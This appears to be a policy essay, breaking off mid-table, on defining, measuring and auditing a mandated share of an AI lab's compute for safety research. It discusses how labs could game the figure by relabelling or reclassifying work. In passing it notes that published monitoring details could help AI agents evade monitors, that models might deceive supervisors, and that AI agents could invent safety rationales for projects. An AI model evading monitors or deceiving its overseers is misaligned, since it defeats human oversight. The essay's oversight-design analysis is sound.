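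Research spending avoids this problem and comes closer to the choice the rescuer cares about, but a firm can shrink the reported figure by reclassifying researchers as product staff or by spreading costs over several years. According to the press reports Epoch AI used, OpenAI's compute costs for 2024 included $1 billion of research compute amortised, or spread, over "multiple years". Suppose the example lab spreads the cost of 10 capability units over five years but charges all its safety research at once. Its research compute costs for the year fall from 55 to 47, and its safety share rises to 10.6 percent.

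Salaries need an explicit rule too. Casper and colleagues leave human labour out of development costs, so a rescuer who used their definition would not count safety researchers' salaries toward the share. A share of research spending, like a share of research compute, shrinks when a struggling firm cuts research, so it also needs a fixed minimum.

### Hours, operations and dollars

Raw GPU-hours are simple to log, but they treat every chip as equal. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents. Suppose the example lab uses 100 million GPU-hours in a quarter and gives safety research 5 million hours on H100s, while everything else runs on GB200s. In raw hours the safety share is 5 percent. In weighted hours it is

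$$\frac{5}{5 + 95 \times 2.53} = 2.0\%.$$

To reach a true 5 percent on the old chips, safety research would need about 11.8 million of the 100 million hours. With Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 0.66 H100-equivalents each, the original 5 million hours would be only 1.3 percent. Friar writes that OpenAI already trains frontier models on premium chips and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper ones, so a lab could easily place safety research on the cheaper chips.

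Weighted GPU-hours correct most of this, but the right weight depends on the work. Epoch AI weights chips by how many low-precision (8-bit) operations each can do in theory. Its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A safety team that tests agents on old chips may therefore be further behind than the weights indicate. The contract should specify a table of weights and a date for revising it. Casper and colleagues suggest updating accounting standards quarterly or half-yearly.

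Arithmetic operations measure the work that chips do. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero that the final model did not strictly need. Operations are a problematic measure for a safety share because research varies in how much arithmetic it does per hour. An experiment that repeatedly stops so that researchers can inspect a model may occupy a chip all day but perform few operations. A floor set in operations would give little credit for that time and favour large, repetitive runs.

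Dollars are useful where outsiders can't see the compute. A safety team that pays to query another company's model, for example, has an invoice but may not know how many operations it bought. Prices vary, though. Anthropic says that short-term compute usually costs more per unit, and Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026. A lab also sets its own internal prices. If the example lab gave its safety team 2.5 units at twice the average price, it could report a safety share of almost 5 percent in dollars while delivering about half that share of its compute.

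Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. For example, a developer can cut costs by replacing human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute, with model-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot. A safety mandate could similarly set one floor in weighted GPU-hours and another in dollars, and require the developer to meet both.

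### The averaging period

A very short measurement period would penalise labs for ordinary scheduling. Anthropic plans its training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). At a lab that does this, the split of compute between research and customers changes during the day, so an hourly floor would produce breaches that reflect only scheduling.

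A more serious flaw is that a yearly average ignores when the lab provides the compute. The example lab owes safety research 5 units a quarter, or 20 over the year. It could provide nothing for nine months and all 20 units in the last quarter. If it released a new model in June, its safety researchers would have had no compute to study the model beforehand, and the compute they received later couldn't affect the decision to release it. The lab would still report 5 percent for the year.

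The method of averaging also matters when compute is growing. Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, so that it uses 100, 141, 200 and 283 units in successive quarters. It gives safety research 20 units in the first quarter and none afterwards. The average of the four quarterly percentages is 5 percent, but safety research received only 20 of 724 units, or 2.8 percent. The contract should divide total safety compute by total compute for the period.

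A quarterly floor with a lower monthly minimum would allow for normal variation and prevent long gaps. For example, the lab might owe 5 percent each quarter and at least 3 percent each month, with a cap on how much it could carry forward. Gan suggests that compute shares could also change when a model reaches an observable capability milestone. Similarly, a rescuer could require a higher share from the end of a major training run until the decision to release the model. The lab would have to report the run before starting it, so that it couldn't choose afterward when that period began.

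## Can safety research be told apart from capability research?

Once a contract fixes the base and the averaging period, the lab and its rescuer still have to agree on which work counts as safety research. This is hard because many projects make a model both safer and more useful.

### Why the line is hard to draw

In most computer systems, engineers can tell a speed improvement from a security improvement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that capability and safety are much harder to separate in AI. A more capable model has fewer random accidents but can do more harm if misused. A model that fits people's preferences better may avoid hazardous behaviour, but it is probably also more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants.

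Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that serves both safety and capability. People compare pairs of answers, and the lab trains a second model to predict their choices. It then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A person may prefer an answer because it refuses to help with a crime or because its code works. The model learns both behaviors in the same run on the same chips, so counting GPU-hours cannot separate them.

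Safety research can also depend on capability research. Researchers can't study whether a strong model would deceive its supervisors without having one, and training one looks the same in a log whether or not anyone later tests it for deception.

An auditor can read the code and the data, but the code for training a model on ethics problems may be almost identical to the code for training it on mathematics. The auditor therefore has to rely on the lab's description of the work's purpose. Even if that description is honest, the purpose can change later. A method for catching errors in a model's reasoning might begin as a safety project and end up being used to train the next product. A lab with capable AI agents can also produce a plausible safety rationale for every project with almost no effort.

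A wrong label affects capability research as well as the safety figure. Suppose the example lab moves 5 of its 50 capability units to safety research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in one of Gan's illustrations, capability research slows by about 5 percent. But if those 5 units keep advancing capability as before, it doesn't slow at all. Gan finds that committing early to a constant safety share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

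### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to count whatever the lab says is meant to make AI safer. This rule is easy to apply and can cover kinds of research that nobody foresaw when signing the contract. But it invites relabelling, where a lab reports existing or unrelated work as safety research. The rescuer could require the lab to write down each project's safety question before starting, and to publish the answer so that a false label would be more embarrassing. Even so, a lab could write down some safety question for most capability projects.

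The compute used by named safety teams is easier to check, since each job on a cluster belongs to a user and each user is on the payroll. OpenAI's dispute with its critics showed one weakness of this rule, which is that it leaves out safety work by other teams. A worse problem for whoever imposed the mandate is that a lab can quickly move a capability group into the safety department, and all of the group's compute then counts as safety compute.

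A contract could instead list the methods that qualify, such as interpretability. An auditor with technical training could check the code against the list without asking anyone about motives. But the list would need regular revision, and the usual names for fields of safety research cover very different kinds of work.

Measuring a project's effect on capability relies least on the lab's own description. The lab would train two copies of a model that differ only in the technique under study, then compare them on tests of safety and general ability. If the technique made the model safer and left its general ability roughly unchanged, the work would count as safety research. But the result comes only after the lab has used the compute. Failed experiments have no effect to measure, although they are a normal part of research, and an insight into how models work may not improve capability until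 another team uses it years later.

The rescuer could also test for additionality, which means asking whether the lab would have done the work without the requirement. This test comes closest to what the rescuer wants to buy, but nobody can observe what the lab would otherwise have done. A lab that already did a lot of safety research would get no credit for it. In a rescue, the test may also exclude little, because a lab near insolvency can plausibly claim it was about to cut all its safety research.

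### What *Safetywashing* measured

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores.

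The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order was the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety. The study treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

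| Area of safety research | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Overseeing models that outperform people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Overseeing models that outperform people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Ethics: recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
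| Ethics: conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Ethics: not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias: questions with too little information to answer | BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Bias: questions with enough information to answer | BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8% |

These results weaken the case for a rule based on lists of methods. Within the ethics category, scores on one benchmark rose with capability almost as closely as any in the table, while scores on two others fell. A lab could have raised its ETHICS score by training a bigger model, but that would probably have made its sycophancy score worse.

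A lab can easily choose a flattering measure of safety. The benchmark BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes disambiguated ones for comparison. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric.

The study provides less evidence about whether a particular project advances capability, because it compared different models, whereas a research project usually changes one model. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models. Yet researchers can still use the score to compare two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may hardly change. A rule based on measured effects should therefore compare versions of one model.

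For the same reason, the study's correlations only partly support its criticism of scalable oversight, the field that tries to supervise models whose work people can't fully judge. QuALITY and GPQA are sets of difficult questions, so it is unsurprising that capable models answer more of them correctly. Researchers also use such questions to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. The correlations don't show whether a better method of supervision would improve the stronger model's general ability.

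The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier, with Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B among the strongest. The correlation between sycophancy and capability in particular could have changed since then, because labs can train against sycophancy. Anyone who wants to use one of these benchmarks in a contract would first need new correlations for current models, which are simple to calculate once the models have been scored.

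### The rules applied to seven kinds of work

The table below applies each rule to seven kinds of work that a lab might report as safety research. "Yes" means the work would count toward the safety share. The method rule here uses a list of research methods, so simply operating a safeguard doesn't qualify.

| Work | Stated purpose | Safety team | Listed method | Little effect on capability | Would not have happened anyway |
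|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on reuse | Partly |
| Monitoring deployed agents | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Misuse filters | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Information security | Arguably | No | No | Yes | No |
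| AI-run alignment research | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Mostly |

Training on human feedback counts as safety research if the contract defines such research by its purpose or method, but not if it defines it by its effects or by whether the lab would have done it anyway. No lab could sell a modern chatbot without some training of this kind. The training also uses a lot of compute, so a lab allowed to count it could meet a modest minimum share without doing anything new.

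Interpretability has the best claim to count as safety research under all five rules. But understanding how a model represents a problem may help researchers make it solve that problem more efficiently, and a lab may also want interpretability tools for finding faults in its products.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks. Testers try to get the model's best performance, which can mean giving it better tools or training it further on the task. The test itself is safety work, but if the lab then uses the test environment to train its next model, it has also produced capability research. The log would show this only if it recorded the environment's use in later training runs.

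Information security keeps thieves from copying a model and may prevent serious harm, but every lab also has a commercial reason to protect its most valuable asset. Whether security counts as safety research matters more for a mandated share of spending than for a share of compute, because security staff use few AI chips but their salaries could be a substantial part of the reported safety budget.

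Alignment research done by AI agents, which OpenAI planned in 2023, may become the hardest case to classify, because it could use almost unlimited compute. An agent able to do alignment research can probably do capability research too, so training it should count as capability research, while running it on a safety question can count as safety research. An auditor can check which question a run addressed far more easily than why the agent was trained.

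### Research and routine safety operations

Monitoring AI agents and filtering misuse do little to advance capability, so they easily pass the test of measured effect. But they fit poorly in a safety research share because most of their compute goes to repeating a known procedure. A lab does research when it designs a new filter and tests how attackers might evade it, but not when it runs that filter on every customer request.

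In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish how they divide their compute, with safeguard classifiers listed separately from safety research. In their illustrative disclosure, a lab uses 4 percent of its compute for these classifiers, which check for misuse, and another 4 percent for what they call non-capabilities research and development. Counting both as safety research would double the lab's reported share from 4 to 8 percent of its compute. As a share of research compute, the figure would rise from 5.9 percent (4 of 68 units) to 11.1 percent (8 of 72), because the classifiers would be added to both the safety total and the research total.

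Compute for safeguards also rises with sales. If customers make twice as many requests, the lab must filter twice as many, and its reported safety compute grows even though its researchers have learned nothing more. A regulator can avoid this by imposing two separate duties, one to operate named safeguards and another to give a share of compute to safety research. A working monitor may well prevent more harm this year than any research project, which is a good reason to require the monitor by name instead of letting the lab choose between monitoring and research.

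Work on tests for dangerous capabilities should be divided the same way. Running an established set of tests before each release is operational work, while developing a test for a danger that existing tests miss is research.

### Defining capability research and counting the rest

In their Supplement C, Dean and Larsen separate capability research from all other research. They count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the lab's internal use of models to support any of these. It also includes compute used to serve customers if the lab trains on the results. Counting this compute raises the capability total in their example from 64 to 66 percent.

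Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't use its remaining internal compute in ways that greatly advance capability. Their wording varies in strictness. They count compute as capability compute if it has "any" positive effect on capability, but they allow non-capabilities research to have "minimal" effects, and they count internal model use as safety if its effects are not "significant". Most disputed work lies between "any" and "significant", so if a contract used both words, the lab and its auditor could each apply a different one.

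Larsen and Dean (2026) want to cap capability research in order to slow AI development, and for that purpose it is enough to separate capability research from everything else. The cap works even if a lab leaves the freed chips running on something pointless. A floor for safety research needs a narrower category, because the compute left after subtracting capability research could include an internal office assistant, work on the layout of an app, or a biology project unrelated to AI risk. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* treats safety research and non-capabilities research as equivalent, and in its example their share rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute. A rescuer who did the same could pay for 11 percent and receive much less safety research.

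Errors also matter more for a floor than for a cap. Suppose the lab in their example wrongly moves 4 of its 64 capability units into the non-capabilities category. Its capability figure falls by a sixteenth, to 60, which might be tolerable under a cap, but its non-capabilities figure doubles from 4 to 8.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the slowdown should persist even when companies rename or adjust their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it lets companies use the remaining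 compute for safety.

Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than the reverse. Defenders of a mandated safety share have reason to agree, since doubtful work then can't count toward the required minimum, but the drawback is greater than under a cap. If narrow safety work proves too difficult to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for it. A cap could still work without that exemption, but a safety share would have no work left to count.

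Another approach is to define only the most worrying capability work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and moving resources away from them once they pass a threshold. This may make the restricted work easier to identify, but the unrestricted remainder is even larger and includes ordinary capability research.

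The rescuer therefore has to define safety research directly. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives a closer example, with separate categories for AI research, safety research and serving customers. A contract could combine a direct definition with Dean and Larsen's boundary, counting work only if it addressed a stated safety question and had no significant effect on capability. Everything else would stay in the base without counting toward the share, so the lab would gain nothing by inventing a safety purpose for its office assistant.

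### What to do with mixed-purpose work

Mixed-purpose work advances both safety and capability. The contract can exclude it from the safety total, split it, or count it according to its main purpose. If 3 of the example lab's 55 research units are clearly safety research, 46 are clearly capability research and 6 are mixed, the safety share could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, depending on how the mixed units are counted.

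| Treatment of the 6 mixed units | Safety compute ÷ base | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude from safety, keep in the base | 3 ÷ 55 | 5.5% |
| Exclude from both | 3 ÷ 49 | 6.1% |
| Split equally | 6 ÷ 55 | 10.9% |
| Count by main purpose, with 4 units mainly for safety | 7 ÷ 55 | 12.7% |
| Count by main purpose, with all 6 mainly for safety | 9 ÷ 55 | 16.4% |

With a floor of 9.1 percent, the lab breaches the contract if mixed work is excluded from the safety figure and complies if mixed work is split between safety and capability. Exclusion is the hardest rule to exploit, provided that mixed work still counts in the base. If the lab may remove mixed work from both the safety figure and the base, it can raise its safety share by calling some capability research mixed. Exclusion may also steer researchers away from useful safety work merely because the work has a commercial use. A rescuer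 who chooses exclusion should set a lower floor than one who accepts mixed work.

Splitting a mixed project's compute equally between safety and capabilities is simple, but it rewards labs for adding minimal safety work. If a lab adds one safety test to a 10-unit capability run, it gets credit for 5 units. Estimating a different split for every project would be fairer in principle, but the estimates would come from the lab. A better rule counts only the extra compute that the safety work required. If the run would have taken 10 units without the safety test and took 10.2 with it, the lab gets credit for 0.2. This works when researchers can remove the safety component and still have a run worth doing, but not for human feedback, where one set of comparisons trains the model to be both helpful and harmless.

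Counting each project by its main purpose avoids calculating fractions, but creates a large reward for crossing the halfway point. A lab gets full credit for a project it describes as 51 percent safety and none for one it describes as 49 percent. A cap on mixed work would limit how much a lab could gain this way. For example, the contract could require the lab to meet at least four-fifths of the floor with clear safety research, and accept mixed work only for the rest.

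### When a rough line may be good enough

Disagreement over the boundary need not make a floor unworkable. Let C be clear safety compute, M mixed-purpose compute and B the base. If the base stays the same under every treatment, the safety share must lie in the range

$$\frac{C}{B} \leq s \leq \frac{C+M}{B}.$$

The classification of mixed work affects whether the lab complies only when the floor falls between the lower and upper figures. If the lower figure is above the floor, the lab complies however mixed work is classified, and if the upper figure is below the floor, it is in breach. In the example above, the range runs from 5.5 to 16.4 percent, so compliance would be open to dispute under almost any plausible floor. With 6 clear units and half a unit of mixed work, the range would be 10.9 to 11.8 percent, and the lab would meet a floor of 9.1 percent under any classification.

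Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so an auditor can ignore many small projects and examine the large ones closely. This is one reason to expect fewer disputes in practice. It helps less with a minimum for spending, since a theoretical project with ten well-paid researchers may use hardly any chips.

The amount of mixed work has to be small compared with the safety share, not just compared with the lab's total compute. If the floor is 9.1 percent of research compute, mixed work that takes up 2 percent of research compute is equal to more than a fifth of the floor.

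A researcher could measure how much compute is in dispute by having two groups of reviewers independently classify the same random sample of projects. If projects are sampled in proportion to their compute, the fraction on which the groups disagree estimates the fraction of compute in dispute. The sample should include projects that the lab labels as capability research, because the reviewers may find mixed work there too.

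To check only for false safety claims, reviewers can sample just the projects that the lab counts as safety. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects with each disclosure. If reviewers found no wrong labels among 30 independent draws, up to 9.5 percent of that compute could still be mislabelled, at 95 percent confidence. With a disclosure every two weeks, half a year would provide 390 draws, and finding no wrong labels among them would lower the limit to about 0.8 percent. These limits assume that reviewers can recognise a wrong label from the description, but a lab would have reason to word the description so that they can't.

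The most informative evidence would come from before the rescue. Labs had little reason to disguise capability research when no floor existed, so the rescuer could have reviewers classify a sample of the previous year's projects from the original code and internal plans, then do the same a year later. If the code and staff were much the same but the amount of work labeled as safety had tripled, the lab probably changed its descriptions more than its research.

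## Could publication or outside recipients replace the need to classify?

Reviewing a sample of projects still requires someone to judge what each project is for. A lab could avoid much of that judgement by publishing whatever it does with its safety compute, or by giving the compute to researchers elsewhere. The AI Futures Project combined both options in one rule in August 2026, and credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, with inspiring it.

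### A share the lab must publish

This rule requires a lab to use a minimum percentage of its compute for safety research that it publishes, or to donate that compute to outside nonprofits working on AI safety. Auditors check that the code and results are public. They no longer have to decide whether a project on supervising strong models is actually about building them.

The AI Futures Project would introduce the rule gradually:

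1. The floor starts at about 5 percent of compute, which is low enough to be tolerable even if the lab effectively spends all of it on capability research.
2. The lab publishes the results of every workload on that compute. It also publishes the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. A researcher who wants to withhold more asks a third-party auditor, case by case. The auditor sees the full records and has to make sure that the lab publishes any capability progress.
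4. The government adjusts these terms until the compute produces safety progress without too much capability progress, then raises the floor to, for example, 25 percent.

The instructions to auditors reverse the usual approach to trade secrets. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made voluntarily in 2024, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should then share it with trusted bodies such as their own government, according to the text quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a lab may not keep capability progress to itself. The exception for architecture fits badly with this, since a better architecture is itself a capability advance.

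The AI Futures Project doesn't expect publication to stop all capability gains. It pairs the 25 percent share for safety research with a 70 percent floor for serving customers, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Its projections assume that the published safety work will advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, doubling the effective share for capability research to 10 percent.

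### Why publishing should deter capability research

If a lab has to publish the work it does with the mandated share of its compute, it has less reason to use that share for capability research, because it would pay for the compute while its competitors used the results for free. It does better to run capability research on the rest of its compute, where it can protect the results, and to use the mandated share for work it doesn't mind sharing. If it does capability research on the mandated share anyway, outsiders can see the code, so a flagrant violation is easy to notice.

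The argument is weaker once the floor is in force. The lab then has to use the compute for published work of some kind, so it pays the same for a capability project as for a safety project, and the cost of the compute no longer affects the choice. Let v be what a capability result is worth to the lab, ℓ what the lab loses because its rivals have the result too, and w what the lab gains from a published safety project. The lab still prefers the capability project if

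$$v - \ell > w.$$

Suppose a more efficient training method would save the lab $30 million, and rivals' use of it would cost the lab $20 million in sales. The lab would still gain $10 million. If the safety project would bring the lab only $5 million through better products and reputation, the lab will choose the training method and publish it.

Publication deters capability research only if the lab would lose a large advantage to rivals by publishing. The loss may be small if the method suits the lab's own chips or data better than anyone else's, or if its engineers have a head start because they already know how to use the method when the paper comes out. Late publication extends that head start, so the contract should set a deadline. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, so a lab that published six months late could have used a result alone for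 about as long as that lead.

A failing lab may have even less to lose by publishing its methods if it has fallen behind, because its rivals may already have found them in secret. But if the lab is still near the frontier, a rescue condition could deter it more than a general law would, because its rivals could read its work without publishing their own.

Labs have also done expensive capability research knowing that they would publish it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recounts that OpenAI released detailed information on the architecture, training and data of its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published how capability varies with compute, data and architecture in 2022. Both companies evidently thought the work worthwhile, but their competitors were less of a threat then, and the industry's later turn to secrecy suggests that labs now expect to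 lose more by sharing.

Publishing research doesn't ensure that it is useful for safety. If auditors check only that the work is public, a lab could meet the required minimum with a biology project or a huge, uninformative experiment. Anyone defending this approach would still have to exclude such work, though they could ask outside researchers to review what the lab published.

Competing labs have the expertise to review published safety work, but their incentives are mixed. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues that if all AI research were public, rival researchers would be among the best placed to expose violations. They would be willing to report a dangerous practice. But a rival that finds a useful training method in a lab's published safety work has a reason to use it quietly, because complaining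 might lead the lab to stop publishing such methods.

### Secrets, hazards and production systems

Some safety results are dangerous to publish, so a lab needs some way to withhold them. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks may include a working method of attack, and a detailed account of a monitoring system may help people or AI agents evade it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI labs, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues warned that research findings can contribute to catastrophic risk.

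The auditor still has to classify redacted work by judging whether the hidden material includes a capability advance. If the example lab publishes 4 of its 5 safety units in full and redacts the fifth, the auditor has one unit to classify instead of five. To keep this work small, a contract could limit how much of the floor a lab may meet with redacted work.

It also matters who controls the redactions. When METR compiled its Frontier Risk Report from information that AI companies supplied, the companies could redact what they liked. Planned Obsolescence reports that for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all of the material, and that once more people could discuss it, they raised many points the group had missed. So even a redaction that is later lifted can delay the scrutiny publication is meant to bring. Letting auditors decide what to redact, as the AI Futures Project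 proposes, would remove the company's veto, but the auditors would also need a time limit.

Labs also want to protect their ordinary trade secrets. Planned Obsolescence supports making all AI research public in principle, but acknowledges that this would essentially wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property. The AI Futures Project wants that degree of openness only under an international agreement. Under a purely American scheme, it would make only safety research public, partly because Chinese developers already make much of their progress by using American models and algorithms. A rescuer has another reason for caution, because if the rescue failed, a buyer would be paying partly for the lab's unpublished methods.

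The AI Futures Project expects labs to respond to a strict publication rule by keeping production code and algorithms out of their published experiments. Researchers might then test a monitoring method on an old model with simplified code and publish everything, but the method might fail on the company's newest model, which was trained differently and runs on other software. A stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it may make the research less informative about the systems that could cause harm.

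### Auditors who estimate the capability gain

The AI Futures Project considers a second design competitive with publication. In it, the lab keeps its safety research private, and third-party auditors verify that the compute goes to safety research. The auditors also estimate how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models, and the government adjusts the floor according to those gains.

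This design lets researchers work on production systems, but it requires auditors to make all the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid. Auditors must also make difficult forecasts about the value of insights that nobody has used yet, because comparing two versions of a model can't reveal it. They would also depend on the lab for the compute and staff to run such comparisons.

Gan finds that a fixed share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability, which suggests how useful the auditors' estimate could be. If safety work has no such effect, a fixed share leaves the risk of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the same kind of rule. If safety compute might advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether it does would close that gap, but knowing whether safety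 research is unproductive would not reduce it. These figures come from a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and Gan assumes that the regulator can learn these facts with certainty and for free.

But Gan and the AI Futures Project would use the information differently. In Gan's model, safety research that also advances capability causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator with this information can require more of it. The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research and would raise the floor only once capability gains looked small. Anyone trying to rescue the proposal needs to choose between these aims before writing a formula for adjusting the share.

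A contract could also combine the two designs by requiring the lab to publish most of the work it counts toward the floor and letting auditors approve unpublished experiments on production systems for the rest. Auditors would then spend their time on the projects where secrecy is most justified.

### Giving the compute or money away

Donating compute or money makes the first check much simpler. If the lab reports giving a university a million GPU-hours, the university can confirm how many it received, and a cloud provider may have its own record. Nobody has to search the lab's internal projects for disguised capability research. Someone still has to decide which recipients qualify, since a nonprofit can do capability research too, but judging a few dozen organisations is easier than judging thousands of workloads.

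The recipient must be independent of the lab. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, controls OpenAI and held 26 percent of the company after its 2025 restructuring, so a transfer from the company to the foundation should not count. The foundation also shows why a contract should count payments rather than pledges. It pledged $25 billion in October 2025 without a time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year, for causes that include health and jobs. In 2024, it paid out about $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research, and $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded.

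OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is a better model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created this fund for independent alignment research. In February 2026, OpenAI added $7.5 million, bringing the total to more than £27 million (about $34 million). OpenAI has no influence over which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients may also get access to compute. A rescuer could likewise have the lab pay for research projects that someone else selects.

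A mandated share would be far larger than these grants. Five percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 is $278 million, more than eight times the whole Alignment Project fund. It would pay for over 200 of the fund's largest grants every quarter. Outside researchers probably couldn't absorb that much money at once without the quality of their work falling, so the mandate would have to phase in the outside funding or allow only part of the share to leave the lab.

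AI companies have pledged compute on that scale, though for a different purpose. In October 2026, 11 firms promised $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in scientific research. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. OpenAI's pledge was about 27 times its grant to The Alignment Project. The White House did not publish over what period the credits would be delivered, how they would be divided among agencies or how they were valued.

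These omissions would make a safety share impossible to verify. Compute credits work like prepaid vouchers that the holder can spend only on compute, as Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* explains. If a lab prices its credits at twice what the compute costs it, and recipients use 60 percent of them, a $100 million pledge costs the lab only $30 million. A contract should count the weighted GPU-hours that recipients actually use, which also gives the lab a reason to make the credits easy to use.

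A failing lab may find it more practical to donate compute than money. Outside researchers can use its idle chips at little extra cost to the lab, but a cash grant takes money out of the company while a rescuer is putting money in.

### What outside researchers lose

Outside researchers usually can't study the models that matter most. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives fellows a stipend, compute support and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows can therefore test how a released model behaves but can't examine an unreleased one halfway through training. When OpenAI announced the Alignment Project grant, it argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced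 models and large amounts of compute. The claim is self-serving but largely true while the labs keep their best models private. OpenAI also acknowledged that independent teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans.

A contract can restore some of this access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the groups can use model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analyse models during training and publish what they discover. A rescuer could require similar access for the recipients of donated compute, but this would bring back the arguments over what the recipients may publish.

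Outside recipients can do little with donated compute unless they have staff who know how to use it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examine their models before release. An analyst at Georgetown University said that the centre lacked the large companies' technical staff as well as their compute (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Donated chips would address only the lack of compute, so a transfer should also include money for salaries.

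The lab loses control over the quality of the work, which is partly intended, because a lab that chose its own recipients could favour uncritical ones or tie the money to agreeable conclusions. Under OpenAI's $2 million commitment to a research network on AI and children, announced in November 2026, the teams control their conclusions and are to publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The same terms would suit a mandated transfer. But independent researchers may choose questions that don't help with the lab's most urgent problems.

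If donations could satisfy the whole floor, the example lab could close its safety team, give away its 5 units and still comply, even though nobody inside it studied the models it was building. The rule could prevent this by capping donations at, for example, 2 of the 5 units and requiring the lab to do the rest of the research itself.

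## How can a lab's compute be counted and the count checked?

When a lab donates compute, the recipient can confirm how much arrived. When a lab keeps its compute, the lab itself has the fullest record of who used which chips. Dean and Larsen describe how to use that record to publish a total that an outside auditor could test. They want to slow capability research, but verifying a safety share would require the same records.

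### From the chip to the published figure

Dean and Larsen propose that each lab keep a database with an entry for every workload, or job that its chips run. Each entry would list the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours, along with other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Workload | Who ran it | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
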